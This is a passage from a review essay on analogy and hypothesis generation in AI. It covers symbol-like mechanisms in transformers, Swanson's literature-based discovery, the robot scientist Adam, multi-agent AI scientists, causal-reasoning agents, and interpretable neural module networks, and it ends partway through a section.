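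The improvement may not be due to counting alone. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in a rearranged alphabet. Difficulty counting letters can't explain the trouble with the moved blank either. Still, a test that mixes analogy with another skill can easily underestimate a model, just as arithmetic mistakes in a physics problem don't show that a person fails to understand physics.

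All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the dispute is weak evidence about what current models can do. It does show that a reasoning process is hard to infer from scores. Later researchers have looked inside the networks for something that works like a symbol.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in transformers

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied an open model, Llama3-70B, on one of the simplest abstract tasks. The model receives two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third. After "lamp river lamp" and "fish door fish", it should complete "stone cup" with "stone". Yang and colleagues call this pattern ABA and compare it with ABB, as in "lamp river river". They chose the words at random so that the model couldn't rely on associations between particular words, and it got 95% right.

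They propose that it does so in three stages, using different attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on where the matching word was, which amounts to labelling the last word as A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look at those labels and predict that the next label is also A.
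3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has the role A in the unfinished example, which is "stone".

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one run of the model into another, an intervention known as activation patching. The first run might use "lamp river lamp … stone cup", which follows ABA. The second would use "river lamp lamp … cup stone", which follows ABB. The correct answer to both is "stone". If the copied activity carried only the word, the answer to the first prompt would therefore stay the same. If it carried the label B, the model should switch to "cup", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. They measured the change as

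s = (patched score for "cup" − patched score for "stone") − (original score for "cup" − original score for "stone")

If the original scores were 2 for "cup" and 6 for "stone", and patching changed them to 5 and 4, then s would be (5 − 4) − (2 − 6) = 5. A small set of heads had large effects of this kind, and a similar test with swapped words identified the retrieval heads. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all the heads were disabled.

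This is much stronger evidence of reusable parts than a correct answer, because the copied label works with whatever words the new prompt contains. But the labels are not perfectly abstract, since the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter when it shouldn't.

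The patching results also don't show that the model uses the same label in every setting. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work on function vectors, internal patterns that represent a task, in which interventions changed a model's behaviour even though the vectors varied with the format of the input. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. The task is also much simpler than the analogy between the atom and the solar system, since it involves only one relation, sameness, and no causes.

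### Must designers build the parts in?

Nobody designed Llama3-70B to have symbol abstraction heads, although the transformer architecture might have made them easy to learn. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to separate the influence of the architecture from that of the data. They looked for symbol-like representations with an intervention at the last word of the completed example:

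new activity = old activity − average activity for ABA + average activity for ABB

If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, this change should make it answer as if an ABA example had been ABB. The flip rate is the proportion of problems where this happens.

With a vocabulary of 100 words, the flip rate was only 5% when the networks first reached 95% accuracy, so they must have been solving most problems in another way. With 500 or more words, the flip rate was close to 100%. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5% to 95% even with 100 words. In another experiment, the researchers restricted some words to role A and others to role B during training. The flip rate fell from 98% with no restricted words to nearly zero when every word had a fixed role, although the networks still did well on familiar problems. With a small vocabulary, the networks failed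 when the researchers reversed the roles.

The architecture mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might favour symbols, one at a time, flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its highest accuracy. Varied data can therefore replace some of the structure that designers might have expected to build in by hand.

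These networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule by a different method, and nobody yet knows how the plain network applies it. A high flip rate is also a modest achievement with only two patterns, since a single internal switch between them could produce it. A system that reasons about atoms and planets needs many relations that it can combine.

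A network that learns to combine relations doesn't automatically learn to make analogies either. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about two groups of invented entities. Each entity in the first group had a counterpart in the second, with the same relations to its neighbours. In the composition test, the network had to chain two familiar facts, as people do when they work out who somebody's grandmother is. In the analogy test, it had to identify an entity's counterpart when that pair hadn't appeared in training.

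The networks learned composition first and analogy later, if at all. With only 100 kinds of relation, analogy never appeared, probably because the network needs varied relations to tell the entities' roles apart. Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, prevented analogy but not composition. Wider networks were consistently better at composition, but analogy worked best at intermediate widths. By default, the researchers held back one of the ten pairs, so each run tested a single unseen pair. With larger groups, analogy took longer to appear.

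When a network succeeded, its vectors for the two groups had lined up, and it could find a counterpart by adding a fixed vector. Suppose "sun" is (1, 2) and "planet" is (3, 1). Adding (4, 0) gives (5, 2) for "nucleus" and (7, 1) for "electron". This works for every pair if the second group has the same arrangement as the first. Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in Gemma and Llama language models, where the groups lined up in later layers. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. Their main task also supplied a special symbol meaning "find the counterpart" and two groups that matched perfectly, so it left out much of the difficulty that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had emphasised.

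Together, these experiments count against the claim that analogy needs parts built in by people, at least for simple patterns. They don't show that analogy is possible without reusable parts, because the successful networks developed reusable representations of their own. In the experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, being able to recombine facts was not enough for analogy.

### Finding a source and explaining it

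Explicit parts may still help a model that can already produce analogies. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) divided the task of writing an analogy for students into stages: find a familiar source, match its parts to those of the concept being taught, write an explanation and evaluate the result. If the concept is the atom and the source is the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun, the electrons to the planets, and the electrons' energy levels to the planets' orbital distances. They tested 12 language models, mostly on SCAR, a collection of 400 scientific analogies written by people.

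Listing the sub-concepts helped when the source had to come from a fixed collection. It raised the average retrieval score of seven search models from 0.557 to 0.673. A language model then chose the best of ten candidates. It picked a source from the reference analogies 17.5% of the time when it had only the names, 24.5% with the correct sub-concepts, and 18.2% with sub-concepts that a model had generated, so most of the benefit depended on having good sub-concepts.

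Giving the models a list of the sub-concepts also made their explanations more similar to those written by people, raising the average similarity from 0.724 to 0.854. This increase probably overstates the benefit, because the human explanations discuss the same sub-concepts, so any text that mentions them will look more similar.

When the models had to generate a source without a collection to choose from, listing the target's sub-concepts raised the success rate by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on average. The measure was lenient, accepting any source whose name was fairly similar to a correct one, so it may have missed some improvement. But a small gain makes sense, because knowing that an atom has a nucleus and energy levels helps in judging whether the solar system is a good comparison but does little to suggest looking to astronomy for one.

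The models were not especially good at matching parts either. The best one, Grok-4-Fast, matched every part correctly in 78% of analogies when it received both lists, compared with a previously reported 86% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Barakat and Kochmar used as a judge, generally rated the finished analogies higher for intuitive sense than for sound mappings. The seven human judges agreed least about the soundness of the mappings, so even a complete list of correspondences doesn't make an analogy easy to check. Barakat and Kochmar tested each stage separately and warn that a badly chosen source would spoil every later stage.

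### Analogy as the reuse of models

*Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen et al., 2025) suggests that analogies save people the effort of building a new model for each situation. The paper represents each situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards.

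Their example is a child who understands door keys and gets a first email account. A parent explains that the password is like a key. The child can then map "locked out without the key" to "logged out without the password", and "get the key" to "recall the password". If *f* maps states and *g* maps actions, and every state has its own counterpart, an exact analogy requires

T_email( f(s), g(a), f(s′) ) = T_door( s, a, s′ )

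where T is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Turning the right key opens the door, so entering the right password must open the account. A different key fails even if it looks similar, and so must another password of the same length. The rewards have to correspond as well. When all this holds, the mapping is a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves structure, and the best plan for the door becomes the best plan for the account.

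Most analogies are partial, so Nagy and colleagues require the equation to hold only for the states and actions that matter. For example, lending a key leaves the owner without it, but sharing a password doesn't. Hesse calls such differences the negative analogy. This one doesn't matter to a child who only wants to log in, but it could mislead a child who shares a password and expects to get it back.

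This differs from the Structure-Mapping Engine in its standard of success. The engine rewards a mapping for covering a large connected system, whereas Nagy and colleagues ask whether the resulting model leads to good decisions at an affordable cost. They choose the model M that maximises the expected reward in the real world, subject to

C_solve(M) + C_construct(M) ≤ C_max

The first term is the effort of working out a plan with the model, the second is the effort of building the model, and C_max is the most effort the child can spend. Reusing the door model reduces both terms. Nagy and colleagues propose that people gradually collect a library of such fragments, for doors, stairs, clocks and so on, and combine several to understand a new place.

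Fragments that work well separately may not work together. A chair is normally for sitting on, and a pedestal is for holding something up. A visitor who sees a chair on a pedestal in a museum should realise not to sit on it, although neither fragment contains that warning. Nagy and colleagues suggest that people might learn such relations between fragments separately. No experiments support their proposal yet, and it does not explain how a person with a large library finds the right fragment when no parent points it out.

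## Can systems built from knowledge pieces generate good hypotheses?

Someone who knows many mental models still has to find the ones worth combining. Scientists have the same problem on a larger scale, because two findings that together suggest a new treatment may appear in journals with different readers. A program that searched published findings and combined them might propose hypotheses that no specialist would think of.

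Generating good hypotheses involves proposing candidates, ranking them by promise, and testing them. A system may be good at only one of these tasks. Proposing candidates usually takes the least work, so a long list of hypotheses is weak evidence that a system is useful.

### Swanson's method

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, showed that published findings could suggest a new medical hypothesis without a new experiment. His example was Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he noticed from article titles that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump, and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both. The articles on fish oil didn't mention Raynaud's, so Swanson himself combined the findings into the hypothesis that fish oil might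 help Raynaud's patients.

The method links A to B in one literature and B to C in another:

- Fish oil (A) lowers blood viscosity (B).
- High blood viscosity (B) goes with Raynaud's disease (C).
- Fish oil (A) may therefore relieve Raynaud's disease (C).

Swanson called such hidden connections "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) lists other connections he proposed, including one between magnesium and migraine.

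A double-blind trial in 1989 supported Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. But Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on both fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining and one was the 1989 trial. The fifth found that fish oil had no significant effect on Raynaud's symptoms in people with mixed cryoglobulinemia, a syndrome that can include them. The symptoms may have a different cause in these patients, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but there is fairly little evidence for Swanson's most famous example.

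Accounts also differ on how much Swanson's method contributed to proposing his hypotheses. In open discovery, a researcher starts from a disease and looks for anything that might treat it. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a treatment and looks for findings that connect it to the disease. *EpiphaNet* describes a search that led from Raynaud's to blood factors and then to fish oil, which sounds like open discovery. Wren writes that Swanson didn't work that way in these examples. If Wren is right, the case shows that published findings can support a hunch, which is much easier than picking fish oil out of everything else in the medical literature.

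### Too many candidates

Wren's data show how large that search would be. He processed nearly 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, and counted two terms as linked if they appeared together in a title or abstract. He found 112,805 distinct terms, such as genes, drugs and diseases, with 10,873,926 links between them.

An average term therefore has about 193 links, which gives roughly 37,000 (193 × 192) two-link routes from each term. The problem is worse in practice because a few terms link to almost everything. "Blood" appears in 17.5% of the records. Wren notes that a starting term is usually linked indirectly to most of the network, which means more than 56,000 terms for a single disease.

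To rank the candidates, he compared how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

M(A, B) = P(A and B) / ( P(A) × P(B) )

If two terms each appear in 10% of records, chance alone would put them together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 4%, M is 4. Wren treated an indirect link as only as strong as the weaker of its two halves, and averaged over the t terms that A and C share:

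score(A, C) = (1/t) Σₙ min( M(A, Bₙ), M(Bₙ, C) )

Suppose fish oil and Raynaud's share only two terms. "Blood viscosity" has an M of 6 with fish oil and 4 with Raynaud's, so it contributes the smaller value, 4. "Patients" has an M of 1.5 with fish oil and 1 with Raynaud's, so it contributes 1. The score is the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5.

The score favoured more specific terms than a simple count of shared terms, which put words like "females" and "development" near the top. But the score ranked fish oil 1,512th for Raynaud's and magnesium 458th for migraine, while the simple count ranked them 1,025th and 166th. The score was much better than the count at recovering established links, but Wren defined the importance of those links by M, which he also used to calculate the score.

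The trouble is partly that each piece contains so little information. A link between two terms doesn't show whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity, so the same chain would lead equally well to a substance that makes Raynaud's worse. Causal relations with a direction and a sign would rule out such candidates, but a program would first have to extract those relations reliably from the articles.

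Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that reduced the number of candidates by ignoring several thousand common words and letting users restrict the search to a category such as dietary factors. Bekhuis reports that experts still had to review the results of such systems. Bekhuis also reports that later developers usually tested their systems by trying to rediscover the links to fish oil and magnesium. A developer who already knows the answer can adjust the filters until the system finds it. As a better test, Bekhuis suggests searching the literature up to a cut-off date and checking whether the results include discoveries from later years.

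### Adam the robot scientist

All three jobs are easier in a narrower subject. Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot scientist that studied baker's yeast and could test its own hypotheses. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes its main parts: a logical model of yeast metabolism, programs that form hypotheses and design experiments, and a laboratory with incubators, plate readers and robot arms.

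Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes encoded them. To find a missing gene, Adam followed these steps:

1. It searched the model for an enzyme with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis, such as "gene YER152C encodes enzyme 2.6.1.39".
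4. It used the model to derive a prediction. If the hypothesis is correct, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to a particular nutrient.
5. The robot grew both strains with and without the nutrient, and a statistical program compared their growth.

Suppose the nutrient raises the growth rate from 0.20 to 0.30 in the strain without the gene, and from 0.32 to 0.33 in normal yeast. The relevant result is the difference between the two increases, 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Testing only one strain or one growth medium could mislead, because the nutrient may help all yeast a little and the missing gene may slow growth for unrelated reasons.

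Adam searches from an enzyme to a foreign gene to a yeast gene, a chain like Swanson's. But its links have definite meanings, and it produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes instead of tens of thousands. Ranking also matters less when hypotheses are easy to test. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could run about 1,000 new experiments a day, so it could test all 20. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes work on a single metabolic pathway that aimed to choose experiments that would identify all the missing genes at the lowest total cost.

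Adam's experiments confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses. The researchers verified three of the conclusions by hand and found evidence for six more in the literature. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard for confirmation as p < 0.05. If all 20 hypotheses had been false, about one would have passed by chance, so luck can't explain the 12 confirmations.

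One of Adam's conclusions, that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, was wrong. It was based on experiments with 11 nutrients that should affect a strain without that enzyme. However, the gene also has a role in a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model could not represent this kind of regulation, so Adam could not generate the alternative hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs.

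Adam's record of its work is a tree of 9,312 research units, ten levels deep. King and colleagues follow one path from the whole investigation to the search for missing genes, then to enzyme 2.6.1.39, gene YER152C, a trial of the nutrient lysine and finally a single repeat of the test with more than 300 observations. Anyone who doubts the conclusion about YER152C can therefore trace it back to the measurements.

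King and colleagues later reused the record's growth measurements for 20 strains, each with one gene removed, and found that removing non-essential enzymes generally improved growth. They also found that a common type of metabolic model failed to predict this. Neither finding required a new experiment, although people chose the questions.

### Teams of language-model agents

In more recent systems, language models do much of the proposing and ranking of hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys several that divide the work among specialised agents, each typically a language model with its own instructions and tools. In Google's AI co-scientist, agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Robin combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data, and revises its hypotheses when results arrive. Both systems still need people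 to do at least some of the physical work.

| System | Proposing | Ranking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson's method | Chains of published findings | Filters and expert review | Clinical trials by other researchers |
| Adam | Gaps in a model and similar genes | Cost of experiments | Adam's own laboratory |
| AI co-scientist | Language-model agents | Debate between agents | Laboratory work by people |

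Google's researchers described three biomedical applications of the co-scientist in 2025, and laboratory tests supported some of its proposals in two of them. Existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells, and some of the targets it suggested for treating liver fibrosis showed promise in small clusters of human liver tissue. Experts helped choose what to test, and results in cells need much more testing before a trial in patients.

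The third application concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that this DNA travels by picking up tails from different viruses. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation within days. However, New Scientist reported that the material the researchers gave the system included their own 2023 paper on such DNA taking viral tails. The system therefore already had a large part of the answer, and its proposal resembles Swanson's linking of published findings more than a discovery from nothing.

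A debate between agents may expose a contradiction or a missing step. But an agent can argue well for a false hypothesis, and the agents have no experimental result to check it against. King warns that systems of this kind can invent references, reason badly and produce plausible hypotheses without experimental support. He also thinks an earlier system, which wrote complete machine-learning papers, produced mostly incremental insights. King designed Adam and defines an AI scientist largely by the closed loop of hypothesis and experiment that Adam had. His classification therefore favours his own approach, but his warnings about unsupported hypotheses don't depend on it.

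These systems differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether separate parts improve hypotheses. A better test would add one part at a time to the same model.

### When the rule changes

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, using a simulated "blicket detector", a task psychologists devised to study causal learning in children. The detector lights up when the right objects are on it. An agent can place and remove five objects, A to E, and must work out which ones matter and whether the detector needs all of those or just one.

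At first, the detector needs both A and B. After a set number of successful activations, the rule changes without warning, and the agent's instructions don't mention that it could. In the harder version, the detector then needs C, D and E together. The agent has 75 actions and may answer at any point.

Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The bare model receives only the task description.
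- The second agent also has a context graph, a map of four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. At each step the model sees the goal of its current stage and the stages it may move to.
- The third agent has the graph and four monitors. For each monitor, a smaller model rates from 0 to 10 how well recent events fit a description, such as a rule that worked several times and then stopped. A score of at least 6 can trigger the monitor, which adds a stage to the graph and tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed.

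Some agents answered before the rule changed, when A and B were still correct. Others caused the change with their last successful activation and then answered immediately, before they could see its effect. These answers were always wrong, however well the agent had reasoned. The harder version gave these results in 50 runs per agent:

| | Bare model | With graph | With graph and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
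| Answered before the change | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered before seeing its effect | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Kept experimenting, right answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Kept experimenting, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |

Alderete and colleagues focus on the runs in which the agent kept experimenting after the change. Accuracy in those runs was 73.3% for the bare model, 93.9% with the graph, and 95.3% with both the graph and the monitors. They conclude that the graph accounts for 94% of the improvement in reasoning, while the monitors mainly stop the agent from answering too soon.

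That division depends on how Alderete and colleagues measured reasoning. The graph and the monitors both affect which runs continue past the change, so the three percentages come from differently selected groups of runs. Across all 50 runs, the agent faced and solved the new rule 44% of the time with the bare model, 62% with the graph and 82% with both parts. By this count, the graph adds 18 percentage points and the monitors add 20. Alderete and colleagues also chose their measure of reasoning after an earlier run had revealed the trap, although they then applied it to every run.

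The bare model was better at revising its hypotheses than their argument suggests. In an easier version, where a single object activated the detector after the change, it was right in 97.5% of the runs in which it kept experimenting. Its overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 77.3% for the graph alone and 89.1% for the full system. In the harder version, each of the eight wrong answers it gave after further experiments named all five objects, so it had evidently given up the old rule but failed to narrow down the new one.

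Whenever the full system adapted to a new rule, the monitor for rule changes had fired first. Alderete and colleagues treat this firing as necessary for adapting, but the bare model often adapted without a monitor. The surprising result from the detector may have caused both the firing and the adaptation. Their experiment also lacks an agent that receives the message without the new stage, so it can't show whether the message or the stage helps.

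The designers wrote all four monitors in advance, including one for this kind of rule change, so the system chose its new kind of hypothesis from a prepared list, as Alderete and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the right kind didn't always improve the score. When the correct objects activated the detector only 70% of the time, the monitor for random behaviour fired in 77% of runs, but the full system scored 73.3% and the other two agents 76.7%. When the order of the objects mattered, the full system scored 30% and the bare model 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

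### Stored causal relations

An agent could also collect its own pieces of causal knowledge. In Wu and Lu's *CauProphet* (2026), after a task, a language model can save a relation between two factors, along with its mechanism, the conditions under which it holds, and claims for or against it. In later tasks, the agent looks for relations that fit the circumstances and builds a small causal graph from them. A tool called Causal Scout compares combinations of hypotheses, rejects those that contradict known facts or the order of events, and suggests observations that would distinguish between the rest.

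CauProphet estimates the probability p that a relation holds from its log-odds, L:

L = h + Σ w(supporting claims) − Σ w(contradicting claims)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

L starts at h. Each weight w is 0.5, 1 or 2, for low, medium or high model confidence in the claim. Suppose h is 0.75, one task supports the relation with high confidence and another contradicts it with medium confidence. Then L is 0.75 + 2 − 1 = 1.75 and p is about 0.85. If a third task contradicts the relation with high confidence, L falls to −0.25 and p to 0.44. Graph searches follow only relations with L above zero, so they will now skip this one.

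This makes it easy to find out why the agent stopped using a relation. However, the probabilities depend on the model's own confidence ratings, and the formula treats the claims as independent, so three tasks that drew on the same news report would count as three pieces of evidence. The history can also be incomplete, because a revised claim in the graph replaces the old verdict and confidence. Written explanations do keep their earlier versions and the reasons for each change.

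In Wu and Lu's main test, agents proposed formulas for ranking Chinese shares by their next-day returns over 12 half-year periods. The score was the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, multiplied by 100. CauProphet averaged 5.15, compared with 4.46 for a similar agent without memory and 4.11 for one that kept text notes.

The improvement over text notes is 25.4%, but it comes entirely from one period. In the second half of 2016, CauProphet scored 8.25 and the agent with notes scored −5.06. Over the other 11 periods, the agent with notes did slightly better, averaging 4.94 against 4.87. During the six periods that included 2016, CauProphet kept the same formula, based on the idea that shares tend to rebound after falling for five days. Its stored explanation and list of rejected alternatives may have prevented a bad switch. That would be useful, but it is a single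 case, and it concerns keeping an old hypothesis rather than finding a new one.

Another experiment is more encouraging about new proposals. Agents searched the same historical data in five rounds, and the score on unseen data rose from 4.21 to 4.82 with the causal store but stayed at 4.19 with text notes. In each of the last two rounds, the agent with notes tried only two formulas, compared with 18 for the agent with the store. The store may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the agent searching.

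CauProphet's most probable answer before events were settled was also correct more often than that of the agent without memory (28.6% versus 21.3%), but both were right on 7 of the 24 questions by the day the outcome was known. In a simulated drone game, survival fell in all three scenarios when Wu and Lu removed the causal store, the task's causal graph and Causal Scout. They ran each scenario only three times, and because they removed the parts together, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

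### Better hypotheses or better records?

The evidence that explicit knowledge pieces improve hypotheses is mixed. Adam's 12 confirmed hypotheses are impressive, but Adam was not compared with a simpler method. Its guesses about genes came largely from a standard search for similar sequences, while the logical model identified the gaps and generated tests for the guesses. In the blicket experiment, the clearest benefit came from guiding the agent through its tests and telling it when to reconsider.

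A system with a knowledge store may also produce a good answer without help from the store. In one of Wu and Lu's case studies, CauProphet analysed a classroom experiment in which pupils practised mathematics with or without AI. It correctly distinguished the higher practice scores with AI from the scores on an exam taken without AI, which showed no clear improvement. CauProphet had found no applicable causal relation in its store, so the answer presumably came mostly from the underlying model, Claude Opus 5.5.

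The benefit to traceability is easier to establish. With Adam, a person can trace a conclusion to individual measurements. With Alderete and colleagues' monitors, a person can see when the system flagged a rule change and what score triggered the flag, although the language model's reasoning remains hidden. Alderete and colleagues claim only that the architecture makes the flagged change easier to locate and audit, not that it makes the model transparent.

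Explicit knowledge also makes it easier to test whether a hypothesis is new to the system. In early work on Adam, researchers gave the program an incomplete model of one pathway and checked whether it could recover the missing links between genes and enzymes. They could inspect the model to confirm that those links weren't there. Nobody can remove a fact from a large language model with similar confidence, since the same information may appear in many forms in its training data. A correct answer from such a model may therefore be a discovery, a recombination of published work or something close to recall.

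Explicit pieces limit what a system can propose. Adam couldn't propose that a gene regulated metabolism through a kinase, because its model had no terms for that. A language model can express almost any hypothesis, including many that nobody has reason to believe. King recommends combining neural networks for flexible search with formal logic for constraints and deduction. In such a system, a language model might have suggested the kinase, but biologists would still have had to add kinase regulation to Adam's model before Adam could determine which experiment would distinguish the two explanations.

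## Does building a model from named parts make it understandable?

People can trace Adam's conclusions because biologists wrote its model, so its statements about genes and enzymes mean what they appear to mean. The parts of a neural network can also have names, such as "find dogs" or "black wings", but designers choose only each part's name and place in the system. Training determines what the part does, and that may not match the name.

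### Explanations from a diagram

Tull and colleagues argue that a model whose parts have known meanings serves as its own explanation. The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and explain its answers afterwards with a separate method. They cite Cynthia Rudin's objection that in practice such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. For example, if explanations of loan decisions are right 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a wrong explanation.

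They draw a model as a diagram of boxes and wires. A box is a process, such as the bank's extractor, and a wire carries a variable, such as monthly income. The diagram alone explains little, since anyone can draw an opaque network as thousands of connected boxes. It also needs an interpretation, which gives meanings to the boxes, the wires and particular values. One wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. With a diagram and an interpretation, people can explain a model in three ways.

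The simplest way to show that an input doesn't affect a decision is to show that no path connects them. Suppose a bank's application form asks for a postcode, and the only program that receives it prints the bank's letters. No path leads from the postcode to the decision, so changing the postcode can't change the decision, and nobody has to test any applications to know that. In a typical neural network, every input connects to every output, so this argument can't rule out the influence of any input.

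People can also change the diagram by replacing a box or fixing the value of a wire, then recomputing everything downstream. Interventions on a causal model are a special case of this. The bank could replace its extractor with one that always returns net pay and count how many decisions change.

The third way, rewriting, uses equations that hold for the model. In one of Tull and colleagues' toy examples, a model of language processes a text in which Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden. Under one equation, if X is with Y, "Where is X?" has the same answer as "Where is Y?". Under another, if Y is in a place, the answer to "Where is Y?" is that place. Anyone can therefore rewrite "Where is Alice?" as "Where is Bob?", and then as "the garden". These steps prove that the model must give this answer. Designers can build such equations into the model, encourage them during training or discover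 them by testing the finished model.

These explanations depend on the labels to different degrees. The argument about the postcode holds whatever the labels are, but it applies only where a wire is missing. A payslip usually shows the employee's address, so the diagram can't rule out that the address affects the decision through the extractor and the wire labelled "monthly income". Rewriting requires equations that are true of the trained model, and if they hold only approximately, small errors can add up over a long chain of steps. Tull and colleagues leave open how a model could learn such structure from data.

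### Programs made of neural modules

Neural module networks are a direct attempt to train parts with names. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced them in 2016, before his work on measuring compositionality. The system translates a sentence or question into a small program, and each step of the program is a neural network with a named job. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

equal( count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])) )

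Suppose a picture contains a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat, and an object detector has drawn a box around each.

1. The *find* module gives each box a probability of containing a dog. Ideally these are 1, 1 and 0.
2. The *filter* module takes those probabilities and keeps only the black dogs, which gives 1, 0 and 0.
3. The *count* module returns 2 for all the dogs and 1 for the black ones.
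4. The *equal* module compares 2 with 1, so the sentence is false.

Anyone who reads the intermediate results can tell which dog made the sentence false.

In 2018 this approach seemed to work extremely well. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD-net, a module network for answering CLEVR's questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured solids. Most modules could pass on only an attention mask, a map that highlights the relevant parts of the picture. TbD-net answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, a record at the time. To check the masks, Mascharka and colleagues measured how often the centre of a highlighted region fell on the right object. Recall was 0.99 and precision 0.98, so the modules missed few objects and rarely highlighted a wrong one.

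The masks also helped the researchers improve the system. In an early version, they highlighted a lot of empty background and couldn't separate objects that were close together. Penalising stray highlights and using sharper image features raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%, so readable parts did not visibly reduce accuracy on this task.

A harder test showed that one module's label was only partly accurate. Mascharka and colleagues trained a version of TbD-net on scenes where cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. When they swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The network identified shapes with a probability of 0.90 in familiar colours but only 0.22 in the swapped ones. Its module for cubes missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, so the module had learned something closer to "cube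 in one of the usual cube colours". The network's recognition of colour hardly depended on shape. Further training on 3,000 images with the new combinations raised accuracy on them to 96.3%.

### When one module does another's work

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested the modules on ordinary photographs. Each problem in the dataset they used, NLVR2, consists of two photographs and a sentence that is true or false. They gave the networks the correct programs, so any fault had to be in the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selects. The highest possible score was 0.89 instead of 1, because the object detector didn't always propose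 a suitable box.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Lightly trained count | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Lightly trained count, context removed | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Lightly trained count, pre-training | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Lightly trained count, context removed, pre-training | 68.7 | 0.47 |

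The network with the flexible count module was nearly as accurate as one with no modules, but its intermediate results were mostly wrong because training scored only the final answer. For the sentence "There is one black dog" and the same picture as before, *find* could return only the black dog, leaving *filter* nothing to remove, and the count would still be 1. *Find* and *filter* could also return meaningless numbers while *count* works out the answer from the picture. All these ways of dividing the work give the right answer, so training does not favour the one specified in the program.

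The flexible count module could take over in this way because it received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though *find* had produced meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes.

A module can also end up doing another module's job because of how words are encoded. Language encoders mix the sentence's context into each word's vector, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may also encode "red". *Find[car]* can then return only the red cars, which makes *filter[red]* redundant. For one sentence about llamas eating, *find[llamas]* selected none of the llamas in the photograph, presumably because none of them was eating.

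Subramanian and colleagues tried three remedies:

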